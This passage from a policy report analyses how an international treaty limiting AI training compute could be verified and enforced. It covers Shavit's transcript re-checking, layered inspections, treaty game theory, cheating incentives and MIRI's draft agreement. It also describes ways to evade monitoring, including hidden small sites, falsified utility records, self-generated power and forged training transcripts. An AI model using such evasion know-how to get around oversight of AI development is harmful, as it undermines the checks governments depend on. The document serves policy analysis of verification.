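| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

A larger run is easier to catch because it needs more sites, and finding any one of them exposes it. American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year, so these numbers of inspections are feasible for a large country. But the same method gives about 90,000 inspections a year for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would need only two sites. The table's figures also depend on inspectors always finding the chips if they are there. If the operator chose the hardest arrangement to find, Parshall's figure for 10²⁶ FLOP would rise to about 6,700.

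Parshall assumes that inspectors can trust the readings from the grid and its customers' meters. That is reasonable when a government is looking for an evader on its own territory, but a cheating government could falsify its own utilities' records. Parshall also sets aside the possibility that either kind of defector could generate its own power, which would keep it out of those records.

### Asking the people who would know

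Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. Spreading a project over many sites adds more people. Parshall estimates that 131 small sites would need at least one or two full-time technicians just for repairs.

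Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors regularly meet employees in person, so that employers cannot easily stop staff from reporting violations. Anonymity and financial rewards would encourage reports. Inspectors could also interview staff who have not come forward and compare their answers. National intelligence agencies can work without the suspected state's cooperation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

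Nobody knows how reliable these methods would be for AI. A government could restrict a secret project to a small, vetted group, which could shrink further as AI takes over more of the engineering. Even so, people can reveal sites too small for a satellite to recognise. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that training spread over small sites opens a gap in enforcement, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and intelligence work could together close it.

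### Which limits could a regime verify?

The four proposals with a fixed limit on training runs set it anywhere from 10²⁴ FLOP, in MIRI's draft treaty, to 10²⁷ FLOP, in two others. A site with 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest that satellites can detect, would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴. Satellites could therefore help verify a ban on runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, at least for unconcealed sites. They would be almost useless for verifying MIRI's limit, because 100 H100s in a container could exceed it within a year.

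A regime meant to preserve a lead could tolerate some hidden sites. Even 100,000 hidden H100-equivalents would be at most 0.2% of the world stock projected for the end of 2026. A training registry could also give governments a good picture of the largest runs while missing many small ones.

Verifying that nobody is training a dangerous model is much harder, and the difficulty depends on how much compute such a model takes. If it takes 10²⁷ FLOP, satellites, electricity records and informants would together have a reasonable chance of exposing the project. If compute needs fall threefold each year, the same model would take 10²⁶ FLOP after about two years, and a site near the limit of satellite detection could then train it in 290 days. After that, the regime would depend mainly on accounting for chips and on people coming forward.

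### Re-running part of a declared training run

Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check this, named after a language model:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware copies the part of the model's weights that the chip holds. It also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly be different if the weights were. The developer stores the weights, and the hash stays on the chip or goes to a trusted server.
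2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and periodic copies of the whole model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, check them for tampering and read their hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching weights and a transcript that accounts for them.
4. Inspectors re-run a few short segments of the transcript, each from one saved copy of the model to the next, and check that the resulting weights are nearly the same.

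The weights will not match exactly, because small differences in the hardware's arithmetic accumulate. If the weights are close enough, inspectors can accept the transcript and use it to add up the run's FLOP, examine its data or test the finished model.

A large run uses many chips, and inspectors need to catch only one of them. For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculated that about 770 checks a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a month of its end. For a run about 13 times larger, 60 checks would be enough. Covering a world stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

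The stock projected for the end of 2026 is 1.7 to 2.2 times the size of Shavit's, which would raise the number of inspectors to between 390 and 510. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many. These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation.

The main unsolved problem is that a developer might forge a transcript that leads to the right weights, and researchers had already fooled earlier versions of the test. Inspectors would have one advantage, because the developer must commit to a transcript before knowing how they will test it. Requiring the developer to register its training data in advance would make forgery harder still, but this works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model generates some of the data during training.

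Re-running is also difficult in practice. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent method, assumes that training systems built for speed are hard to replay exactly. It instead compares gradients, the signals used to adjust the weights during training, and allows for the differences that honest re-running produces.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues combined re-running with other methods into six layers of verification. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them. They designed the layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and smaller projects could escape some layers.

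| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the programs and data they used | Early versions exist but are probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Needs research; the strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Inspectors re-run samples of declared work, and meters show whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | Needs research, sensors and secure computers for the analysis |
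| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence independently | Already exists |

The layers can reinforce one another. For example, a government that wanted to defeat the security features in its chips would need engineers to find a weakness or alter the hardware, and any of them might talk. Baker and colleagues consider satellite images and visits to suspected sites useful additions, but too easy to evade to count as layers.

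Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras at declared sites almost immediately. They estimate one to four years for secure areas within chips that can run approved programs without exposing the data, and two to five years for flexHEG, a sealed enclosure with a second processor. They have low confidence in these estimates, which assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

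Under one of their proposals, inspectors would let a group of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but restrict the data entering and leaving the group. The chips could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a larger training run, and inspectors would not need to read the developer's code. The restriction would not stop a training run small enough for the group itself, and 128 H100s could exceed MIRI's limit in under eight months.

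Researchers have begun to develop the sensors and taps. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a data centre's power draw and built a detector that uses the rhythm of that draw to distinguish training from answering users. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements from a real Nvidia H200 chip. For network taps, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would hash and timestamp all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, so a developer could later show its declared work produced that traffic.

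None of this yet gives inspectors a system they could use against an uncooperative government. In April 2026, Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection mistakes other computing for AI training. Without that error rate, a regulator cannot tell how many honest data centres it would accuse.

### Checking a model without stealing it

An inspector who could copy a developer's weights could give a rival the whole model. To prevent this, Shavit proposes a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have reason to trust and that has no outside connection. The developer first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcript. It later brings the data and weights into the cluster, where software checks that they match the hashes, re-runs the chosen segments and reports whether the run passed.

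Baker and colleagues describe how two rivals might share such a cluster. The inspecting side supplies and guards the computers so the developer cannot rig the test. The developer controls the surrounding room, blocks radio signals and searches people as they leave, so only the agreed result gets out. That result could be a single "pass" or "fail". Human auditors could investigate more flexibly if they saw intermediate results, but they would also learn more of the developer's secrets.

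Other checks also need protections against leaks and spying. Developers could escort inspectors, as countries do in nuclear inspections, or send selected servers to a neutral site after removing their storage. Each side could take apart a random sample of the sensors and taps to look for spying equipment. Whistleblowers and interviewees could answer a narrow, agreed set of questions about compliance without describing how the model works.

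Confidential computing could let an inspector's program test a model on the developer's chips without revealing the weights. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. It is probably not yet secure enough to use against a hostile government. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security technologies in 2024.

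Trusted clusters avoid some of these weaknesses, but inspectors need chips that they trust and that can reproduce the developer's work. Chinese inspectors might suspect a hidden flaw in Nvidia's chips, and American inspectors might suspect one in Huawei's. The developer could convert its code to run on the inspectors' hardware, which would make cheating harder, but the test would then have to allow for more numerical differences. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and advise governments to start work on it well before an agreement needs it.

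## What makes joining and complying pay better than defecting?

A state joins a compute agreement if it expects to do better inside than outside, and complies if it expects to do better by complying than by cheating. Inspectors can detect violations, but they can't give a state a reason to comply.

An agreement can achieve little even if all its members comply, because so few states have joined. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, points out that international law expects states to keep the treaties they sign but does not oblige them to sign any. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* stresses that members also need a reason to stay. The calculation is much the same as for joining, since a state that would gain by staying out would usually gain by leaving.

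### Why only three states out of a hundred join

In the simplest version of Barrett's model, each state either restrains itself or carries on as before. A state that restrains itself loses *c* and provides a benefit of *d* to every state, inside or outside the treaty. Members choose what is best for them as a group, so they restrain themselves only if there are more than *c* ÷ *d* of them. A smaller group would lose more than it gained. Barrett shows that membership stops growing at the smallest whole number above *c* ÷ *d*.

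Suppose each of 100 states would give up 2.5 by restraining itself, and its restraint would benefit every state, itself included, by 1. No state would restrain itself alone, because it would give up 2.5 to receive 1. Three states join, because three is the smallest group whose members gain from restraint. Each receives 3 and gives up 2.5, a gain of 0.5. If one left, the other two would each be giving up 2.5 for a benefit of 2, so they would stop too and the leaver would lose its 0.5.

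A fourth member is in a different position, because the other three will carry on without it. By leaving, it gives up a benefit of 1 and saves 2.5, so it ends up 1.5 better off. The same is true of every later member:

| Other states in the treaty | Payoff from joining them | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0, because the two give up |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 49 | 47.5 | 49 |
| 99 | 97.5 | 99 |

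If all 100 states restrained themselves, they would gain 9,750 in total. The treaty of three produces only 3% of that, or 292.5, and nearly all of it goes to states outside the treaty. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* (2013) notes that stable membership never exceeds three in the basic model of environmental treaties, though it may grow once the model includes trade.

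Members could threaten to abandon the treaty as soon as anyone left. If everyone believed the threat, all 100 would stay. But after one departure, the other 99 would each get 96.5 by keeping the treaty and nothing by abandoning it, so they would want to renegotiate. Barrett treats a threat as credible only if the states that have to carry it out would not collectively prefer to drop it.

In the model, a treaty without outside penalties keeps every state in only when each gains little from it. If restraint cost 99 instead of 2.5, all 100 states would join, because the rest would have no reason to continue if any state left. But each state would gain only 1.

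### Penalties and minimum membership

A penalty of at least 1.5 on every outsider cancels the gain from leaving, so every state stays in. The penalty has to come from another part of the states' relations, such as trade, because members who punish an outsider by giving up their own restraint also hurt one another.

Most such penalties grow with membership. If an outsider loses 0.03 for each member that refuses to trade with it, a treaty with 20 members imposes a loss of 0.6, which is less than the 1.5 the outsider saves by staying out. At 50 members the loss equals the saving, and above 50 every remaining outsider is better off joining. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) therefore says that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. Countries are better off joining if enough others join, but a treaty that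 starts too small may stay small.

A minimum-participation clause can get a treaty past this point. It delays all obligations until a set number of states have ratified, so no state has to restrain itself while too few others have joined. The clause does less to stop free riding. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed 20 ratifications to take effect, and 116 countries had ratified the first by 1997. Barrett infers from such cases that the minimum mainly helps states coordinate, since few of the later members can have believed that the treaty depended on them.

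A very high minimum for participation makes each member's decision to join matter more, but it also lets members block the treaty by staying out. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and has still not entered into force. A compute treaty could set its minimum as a share of the world's AI compute instead of a number of states. With a minimum of 80%, the United States and China could bring the treaty into force by themselves, but it could not take effect without the United States.

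### When every member is decisive

A ban on dangerous systems may follow the weakest-link rule, under which nobody is safe unless everyone holds back. Suppose the benefit is worth 10 to each of the 100 states, but only if they all hold back. A state that leaves gains 2.5 and loses 10, so it will stay without the threat of a penalty if it expects the others to stay. The others' threat to abandon the ban after a single departure is credible in this case, because they would otherwise be giving up 2.5 each for nothing.

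A state that values the benefit too little gains by leaving unless the others pay it to stay. If one state valued it at only 2, it would gain 0.5 by leaving, and the other 99 would lose 7.5 each, or 742.5 in total. They could easily afford to pay it slightly more than 0.5 to stay.

Smallpox eradication shows that such payments are possible but not automatic. According to *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), some countries could not eliminate the disease without help, so eradication depended on other countries paying for that help. Raising the money was difficult even though the world's benefits from eradication were more than 400 times its costs.

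Nobody wanted smallpox, but some governments and companies want the most powerful AI they can build. A payment of 0.5 would persuade a state that is merely indifferent to the danger. A state that expects to win the race would also want compensation for giving up that victory, and it could ask for even more once it knew that its participation was decisive.

The real incentives probably lie between the two models. If each actor that holds back reduces the total risk, the remaining members have some reason to keep complying after one leaves. That makes the treaty more robust, but it also lets the leaver free ride on their restraint again.

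### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989 and phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. At the time, manufacturers depended on CFCs to make refrigerators, aerosols and electronics. UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Members also agreed to ban imports from non-members of listed products that contained these chemicals, such as refrigerators.

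South Korea is the best evidence that these rules mattered. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) reports that the country's production of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990, and that it could probably have become self-sufficient. But the protocol threatened its access to the American and European markets, and South Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

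The Montreal Protocol's trade rules were not enough to persuade India and China to join, and both asked for money. Developing countries already had an extra ten years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals, but few joined until members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to cover their additional costs. The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million for India and China. By 1997 the protocol had 163 members. The OECD judged that nobody could separate the effect of the trade rules from the effects of the money, the new substitutes and public concern about the ozone layer.

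The protocol also had an easier task than a compute treaty would. Barrett argues that the benefits of banning CFCs exceeded the costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no other country acted. Companies then found substitutes faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. A developer that gives up a frontier training run has no comparable substitute.

### What a tariff can and cannot buy

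*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) tested trade penalties in a model of 15 countries and regions. Club members agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and found that no country or region joined without a tariff.

Small tariffs could make joining worthwhile. In one example with a carbon price of $25 a ton, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining a club that had no tariff. With a 4% tariff it would gain $44.1 billion, partly by avoiding other members' tariffs and partly by charging its own. Across the simulations, a 3% tariff was enough to secure all the possible gains from cooperation at carbon prices of $25 or less.

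With a target carbon price of $100 a ton, some regions stayed out even when the tariff was 10%. With moderate tariffs, the average carbon price across the world was lower under the $100 target than under the $50 target, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A compute treaty could fail in the same way. Limiting training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP would restrict members much more than limiting them to 10²⁷, so a strict treaty with weak penalties might produce less restraint than a moderate one.

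Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is doubtful for a country the size of China. In *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, Eichner and Pethig (2015) found that even threatening a trade embargo, a stronger measure than Nordhaus's, could stabilise an agreement only in some cases and was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive in others.

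A small tariff is also easier to sustain than a refusal to sell chips. In Nordhaus's model, a country gains by imposing the tariff. A country that refuses to sell chips loses revenue, unless chips are so scarce that another customer will buy them at the same price.

### The nuclear bargain

Al Ramiah and colleagues take the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as one of their models. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they can get help with civil nuclear technology, and the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. About 190 states have joined.

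India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three are nuclear-armed, although Israel has not confirmed it. Each faced hostile neighbours and valued a weapon more than civil nuclear technology. India obtained much of that technology anyway in 2008, when the countries that coordinate nuclear exports exempted it from their usual requirement that buyers allow inspections at all nuclear sites. An exemption like this weakens the bargain for everyone else, because it shows that an important enough outsider can get the technology without giving up its weapons.

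North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea kept the reactor in which it had made plutonium while it was a member. Severe sanctions followed the test but did not reverse the programme. A compute treaty that rewarded its members with chips would face the same problem, because a member could leave and keep using the chips unless they stopped working when it left.

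The precedents carry over to chips only in part:

| What helped earlier treaties | Does it apply to AI chips? |
|---|---|
| Members controlled something that outsiders needed | Yes for most states, but less so for China, which makes its own chips |
| The main participants could afford restraint | Yes for states without frontier developers, but much less so for the leaders |
| Customs officers could identify the restricted goods | Yes for chips, despite smuggling, but rarely for AI services |
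| Members lost little by penalising outsiders | Only if chipmakers have other customers |
| One violator could not gain a decisive advantage | True of CFCs, but possibly not of AI |

### When does cheating pay?

Economists call a treaty like Barrett's self-enforcing because no state gains by joining or leaving. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, consider the term misleading because economists use it to predict how many states will join, but it does not explain who makes the members comply.

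Barrett argues that a penalty large enough to keep states in an agreement is also large enough to make them comply. A state that cheats can do no worse than act as if it had left, so the same penalty deters both cheating and leaving. This works only if everyone can see what each state does. In the example with 100 states, a state that cheats secretly gains 1.5, the same as one that leaves. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the penalty must be at least 6 for the expected loss to match that gain.

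More generally, a member has a reason to comply if:

gain from cheating < (chance of detection × penalty) + (chance that the regime collapses × loss from the collapse)

Suppose a developer could make $2 billion from a forbidden training run, with a 50% chance of being caught and fined $3 billion. It also thinks there is a 10% chance that its cheating would bring down the agreement, which would cost it $10 billion because its rivals would start racing again. The expected cost of cheating is $2.5 billion ($1.5 billion from the fine and $1 billion from the possible collapse of the agreement), so the developer complies. If the chance of detection fell to 30%, the expected cost would fall to $1.9 billion and cheating would be profitable.

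Now suppose the developer believes the run has a one in ten chance of producing a system worth $1 trillion to it. The expected gain is $100 billion, and at a 50% chance of detection the fine would have to reach $198 billion to outweigh it. Ordinary fines, including the maximum under the EU's AI Act, are far smaller.

Some companies could not pay such a fine. If the new system gave its developer a decisive military or economic advantage, other parties might be unable to collect the fine at all. The developer would also care less about the agreement's collapse, since it would expect to win the race that followed. Both terms on the right of the formula therefore shrink when the gain on the left is very large.

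Catching the run before it ends works much better, because the cheat loses the prize as well. If inspectors have a 50% chance of stopping the run in time, the expected gain falls to $50 billion and the necessary fine to $98 billion. With a 90% chance, the expected gain is $10 billion and a fine of $10 billion is enough. When the prize is decisive, fast detection and the power to switch off chips therefore deter cheating better than higher fines do. Petrie and colleagues make a similar case for enforcement built into the hardware, which could restrain powerful states that can resist punishment and terrorists who are indifferent to it.

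Members could also pay in advance. In a refunding club, states pay into a common fund when they join and get money back according to how much they have cut their emissions. A compute agreement could hold deposits from its members and return them in stages after successful inspections. This would avoid the need to collect fines, but states would have to trust the fund's managers. A deposit big enough to outweigh a decisive gain from defecting would also deter almost every state from joining.

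### How large can a fine be?

Inspectors sometimes wrongly accuse honest developers, and a larger fine makes those mistakes more expensive. *The AI Regulator’s Dilemma*, an informal model posted online in August 2026, combines this problem with the two conditions. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against AI-assisted writing. That is a reason to be cautious about the text, but the algebra is correct and short enough to check.

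A developer has three options. Staying outside is worth zero by definition, and the others are worth:

following the rules = *V* − *C* − *p*ₕ*F*

cheating = *V* + *G* − *H* − *p*ᶜ*F*

*V* is the value of membership, *C* the cost of following the rules, *G* the additional gain from cheating, *H* the cost of hiding it and *F* the fine. A cheat has a probability *p*ᶜ of paying the fine, and an honest developer has a smaller probability *p*ₕ of paying it by mistake. Following the rules beats both alternatives only if the fine lies between two limits:

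(*G* + *C* − *H*) ÷ (*p*ᶜ − *p*ₕ) < *F* < (*V* − *C*) ÷ *p*ₕ

Members cheat if the fine is below the lower limit, and honest developers don't join if it is above the upper one. In the post's example, *V* = 0.48, *C* = 0.20, *G* = 0.35 and *H* = 0.10, with a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 6% chance of fining an honest developer. Any fine between 1.02 and 4.67 then works.

| Change to the example | Lowest fine that stops cheating | Highest fine that honest developers accept |
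|---|---|---|
| None | 1.02 | 4.67 |
| Inspectors catch 25% of cheats | 2.37 | 4.67 |
| Inspectors wrongly fine 20% of honest developers | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| The gain from cheating rises to 10 | 22.95 | 4.67 |

No fine works in the last two rows. Too many false accusations narrow the range of workable fines from both ends until none is left, so the lack of error rates for power-based detection is a serious obstacle to using it as grounds for a fine. A large gain from cheating also eliminates this range. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens once the gain exceeds about 1.95, or four times the value of membership.

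All these inputs are illustrative. The post acknowledges that the model covers one developer making one decision, compares uncertain outcomes only by their expected value and ignores interactions between the inputs. The model also assumes that the value of membership rises in proportion to the share of frontier AI capacity that the agreement covers and verifies. With a fine of 1.46, joining is worthwhile only if that share is above 36%.

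That threshold depends on members getting something that outsiders do not. In Barrett's model, wider membership helps outsiders as much as members, so no level of coverage would make joining worthwhile on its own. Access to chips or markets could give members an advantage, but a general reduction in risk would benefit outsiders too.

### What could members offer or withhold?

The most obvious reward for joining is shared compute. In the example with 100 states, compute worth 1.5 to each member would have the same effect as a penalty of 1.5 on outsiders. It would cost much more, because members must deliver a reward to everyone who joins, whereas a penalty that deters defection is seldom imposed. The states with the most to gain would have to pay for the others, as rich countries did under the Montreal Protocol. If each member instead paid in 1.5 and received 1.5, whether or not anyone else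 joined, none would be better off.

Sharing compute can also strengthen a future defector. A gift of 10,000 H100s, for example, would allow a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP within a year. Members could avoid this by keeping the chips in their own data centres and offering remote access, which they could monitor and cut off. The recipient would then depend on the members' goodwill, and might prefer a smaller number of chips of its own.

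Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing finished models instead. Their proposed hardware would let a state run another country's model privately on machines in its own territory, without being able to copy the model, alter it or remove its safeguards. Access could be irrevocable, which would reassure a government that feared being cut off. But members then could not withdraw it from a state that cheated or left the agreement. Members might do better to guarantee permanent access to today's model and make access to each new model depend on compliance.

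Technical aid suits states that are willing to comply but cannot afford to. It could pay for chip registries, customs systems and inspectors in countries such as Malaysia, much as the ozone fund paid for new equipment and training. It is cheap compared with the data centres concerned, but it would do little to dissuade a government that wants its own frontier model.

Import bans on outsiders' AI services would put pressure on developers that need foreign customers. A member could block a chatbot that openly runs on a forbidden model, but it would struggle to detect that the same model had been used to translate a manual or write a piece of software. The Montreal Protocol's members had the same problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them. An expert panel reported in 1993 that CFCs were undetectable in some of these products, including electronics cleaned with them, and that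 detecting them in the rest would cost far more than it was worth, so members dropped the idea of restricting these imports. Open-weight models are even harder to block, since users can download them for free.

A ban on AI services would not affect many dangerous projects, such as a military model that its owner never sold, because they would have nothing to export. Nordhaus found a similar weakness in tariffs based on the carbon content of goods, which barely affect American coal-fired power because the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A tariff on all of the outsider's goods would still impose a penalty, but it would also hurt companies with no connection to AI and make retaliation more likely.

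The order in which members use these tools may matter. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* found in a theoretical model that the best policy is to use rewards while few actors cooperate and switch to penalties once cooperation reaches a certain level. This fits the trade penalty described above, which is weakest when a treaty has few members and grows as more join. It also fits the history of the ozone treaty. Money brought in India and China, and the shrinking market outside the treaty then gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

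### Are penalties on outsiders fair?

Critics can object that a compute treaty would freeze the present distribution of power. A few American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and a limit on new training would leave them with the best models. Critics have made the same complaint about the NPT for decades, because the recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. A later start for poorer countries, as under the Montreal Protocol, would not answer the objection, since those countries would be waiting for permission to do what others had already done. A better reply would be to put the strictest limits on the leaders and guarantee other members use of the leaders' models, though the leaders might not accept those terms.

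A penalty on outsiders also pressures countries to join, although joining is supposed to be voluntary. Nordhaus defends the penalty as a charge for harm to others. In his model, the United States would cause $16 billion a year in climate damage abroad by staying outside, and a 2% tariff would cost it $10 billion, which is less than the harm. This defence is weaker for AI because nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm from one more training run. Members therefore cannot show that a penalty is proportionate, and a government that doubts the danger will see the penalty only as an attempt to hold its country back.

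The Montreal Protocol partly answers this objection too. UNEP's text allows members to trade with a country that has not joined if they find that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to prove it. A country can therefore avoid the penalty by complying, even if it refuses to sign. A compute agreement could make the same offer to an outsider that kept within the training limit and admitted inspectors, although the members would still judge whether it had complied.

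Coercion can also fail to make a country join. South Korea gave up a CFC industry that could probably have supplied its whole market, because it needed to sell electronics to members. China has a much larger domestic market, and a penalty might only make it try harder to produce the chips it would need to stay outside the agreement.

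## Can a coalition succeed while some countries stay outside it?

If rewards and penalties fail to bring every country into a compute agreement, the members need a way to stop the rest from building what members have given up. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty and its 2026 essay on countries that don't join set out the most detailed plan for this. MIRI argues that a coalition can prevent superintelligence without every country joining if it includes the United States and China, keeps advanced chips from outsiders and is willing to use force as a last resort.

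### What MIRI's agreement would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site; approved methods only |
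| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or network | Must be in a declared and monitored site |

The separate limit on older models exists because between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have published weights, so nobody can stop people from using them, but members could prevent anyone from improving them much. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

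MIRI chose 16 chips to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently on 8-bit numbers pass 10²² FLOP in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own them.

Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and bring it into a monitored site. Big data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would use them remotely. In MIRI's own timetable, inspectors register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 1,000 by the tenth, but they register those near the 16-chip limit only in the second year. The draft's 120-day deadline is therefore much too short for the clusters that are hardest to find.

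Outsiders could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. Members would need American and Chinese consent even to sell chipmaking machines to each other, because a member could build a factory and then leave. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only two would control exports of chipmaking equipment, and only MIRI's discusses restricting outsiders' access to members' cloud computing.

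MIRI expects outsiders' existing chips to matter less over time as they wear out and become obsolete. Whether they do depends on how fast algorithms improve. If half of an outsider's chips fail within three years, but the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, that model will need 27 times less compute by the end. The remaining chips could then train models that would once have required about 13 times the outsider's original stock.

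### Restrictions that follow researchers abroad

If the compute needed for training kept falling, ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. The agreement would therefore restrict research on better general training methods, on ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

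Members would have to stop their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or otherwise assisting prohibited research anywhere. A researcher who moved to a country outside the agreement could still face arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work, much as an international centre founded in 1994 kept Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs.

MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could plausibly keep in touch with that many people. But because the pool is small, an outsider could gain a great deal by recruiting a few of them. MIRI concedes that a project taking a very different approach to AI might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware, which would make it hard to detect. The American government would also face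 a constitutional problem, because the courts have never settled whether it can restrict information that private citizens develop themselves, even about nuclear weapons.

### A council with two vetoes

An executive council would run the agreement, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. It would decide by consensus, so neither country could be outvoted. This is probably the only arrangement that either would accept, but it has a serious weakness. The council must consent to any surprise inspection of a suspected site and to any finding that a member has broken the rules, so the agreement as drafted would let either country block an inspection of its own territory.

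The draft also limits these inspections to 20 a year in each country. Parshall estimated that finding a 10²⁶ FLOP run hidden across small sites would take about 2,600 inspections a year. National authorities would have to do most of that searching, and a cheating government would control the authorities searching its own territory. MIRI relies instead on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other independently.

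The rules for leaving have a similar weakness. A departing member would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A small state might comply under pressure, but the United States could refuse. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents alone, if they could work together, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days. MIRI mentions stronger safeguards that it left out of the draft, including switches that would let each side disable the other's chips, licences that need several countries' approval, and data centres in third countries.

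### What MIRI concedes

MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the agreement soon. It accepts that a halt would mean losing useful AI and the American lead, would impose costs on industry, and could expose secrets to inspectors. The agreement's surveillance powers could help an authoritarian government, though MIRI thinks an uncontrolled race would concentrate power more dangerously. MIRI describes the agreement's numerical limits as guesses.

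The chips are another risk. If members destroyed their chips and dismantled the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI would keep both so that people can continue to use existing AI, and accepts that this would leave much less warning time.

The draft's most pressing weakness may be that it restricts training far more than the use of finished models. MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much AI research on their own. It warned that once models were, an agreement would also have to control what they are used for, which is much harder to verify. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that AI development might soon involve little or no human work (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). If he is right, a member could obey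 every training limit while using its existing models for forbidden research on permitted chips.

### Looser limits and a conditional treaty

Other proposals set different thresholds and attach different rules to them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares several, including plans by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. The last column of the table below applies the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

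| Proposal | Threshold in FLOP | Rule above it | Time for 100 H100s to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | Regulation | 7 hours |
| MIRI | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 3 days |
| Bilge | 10²³ | Only a joint international laboratory may train | 29 days |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Regulation | 290 days |
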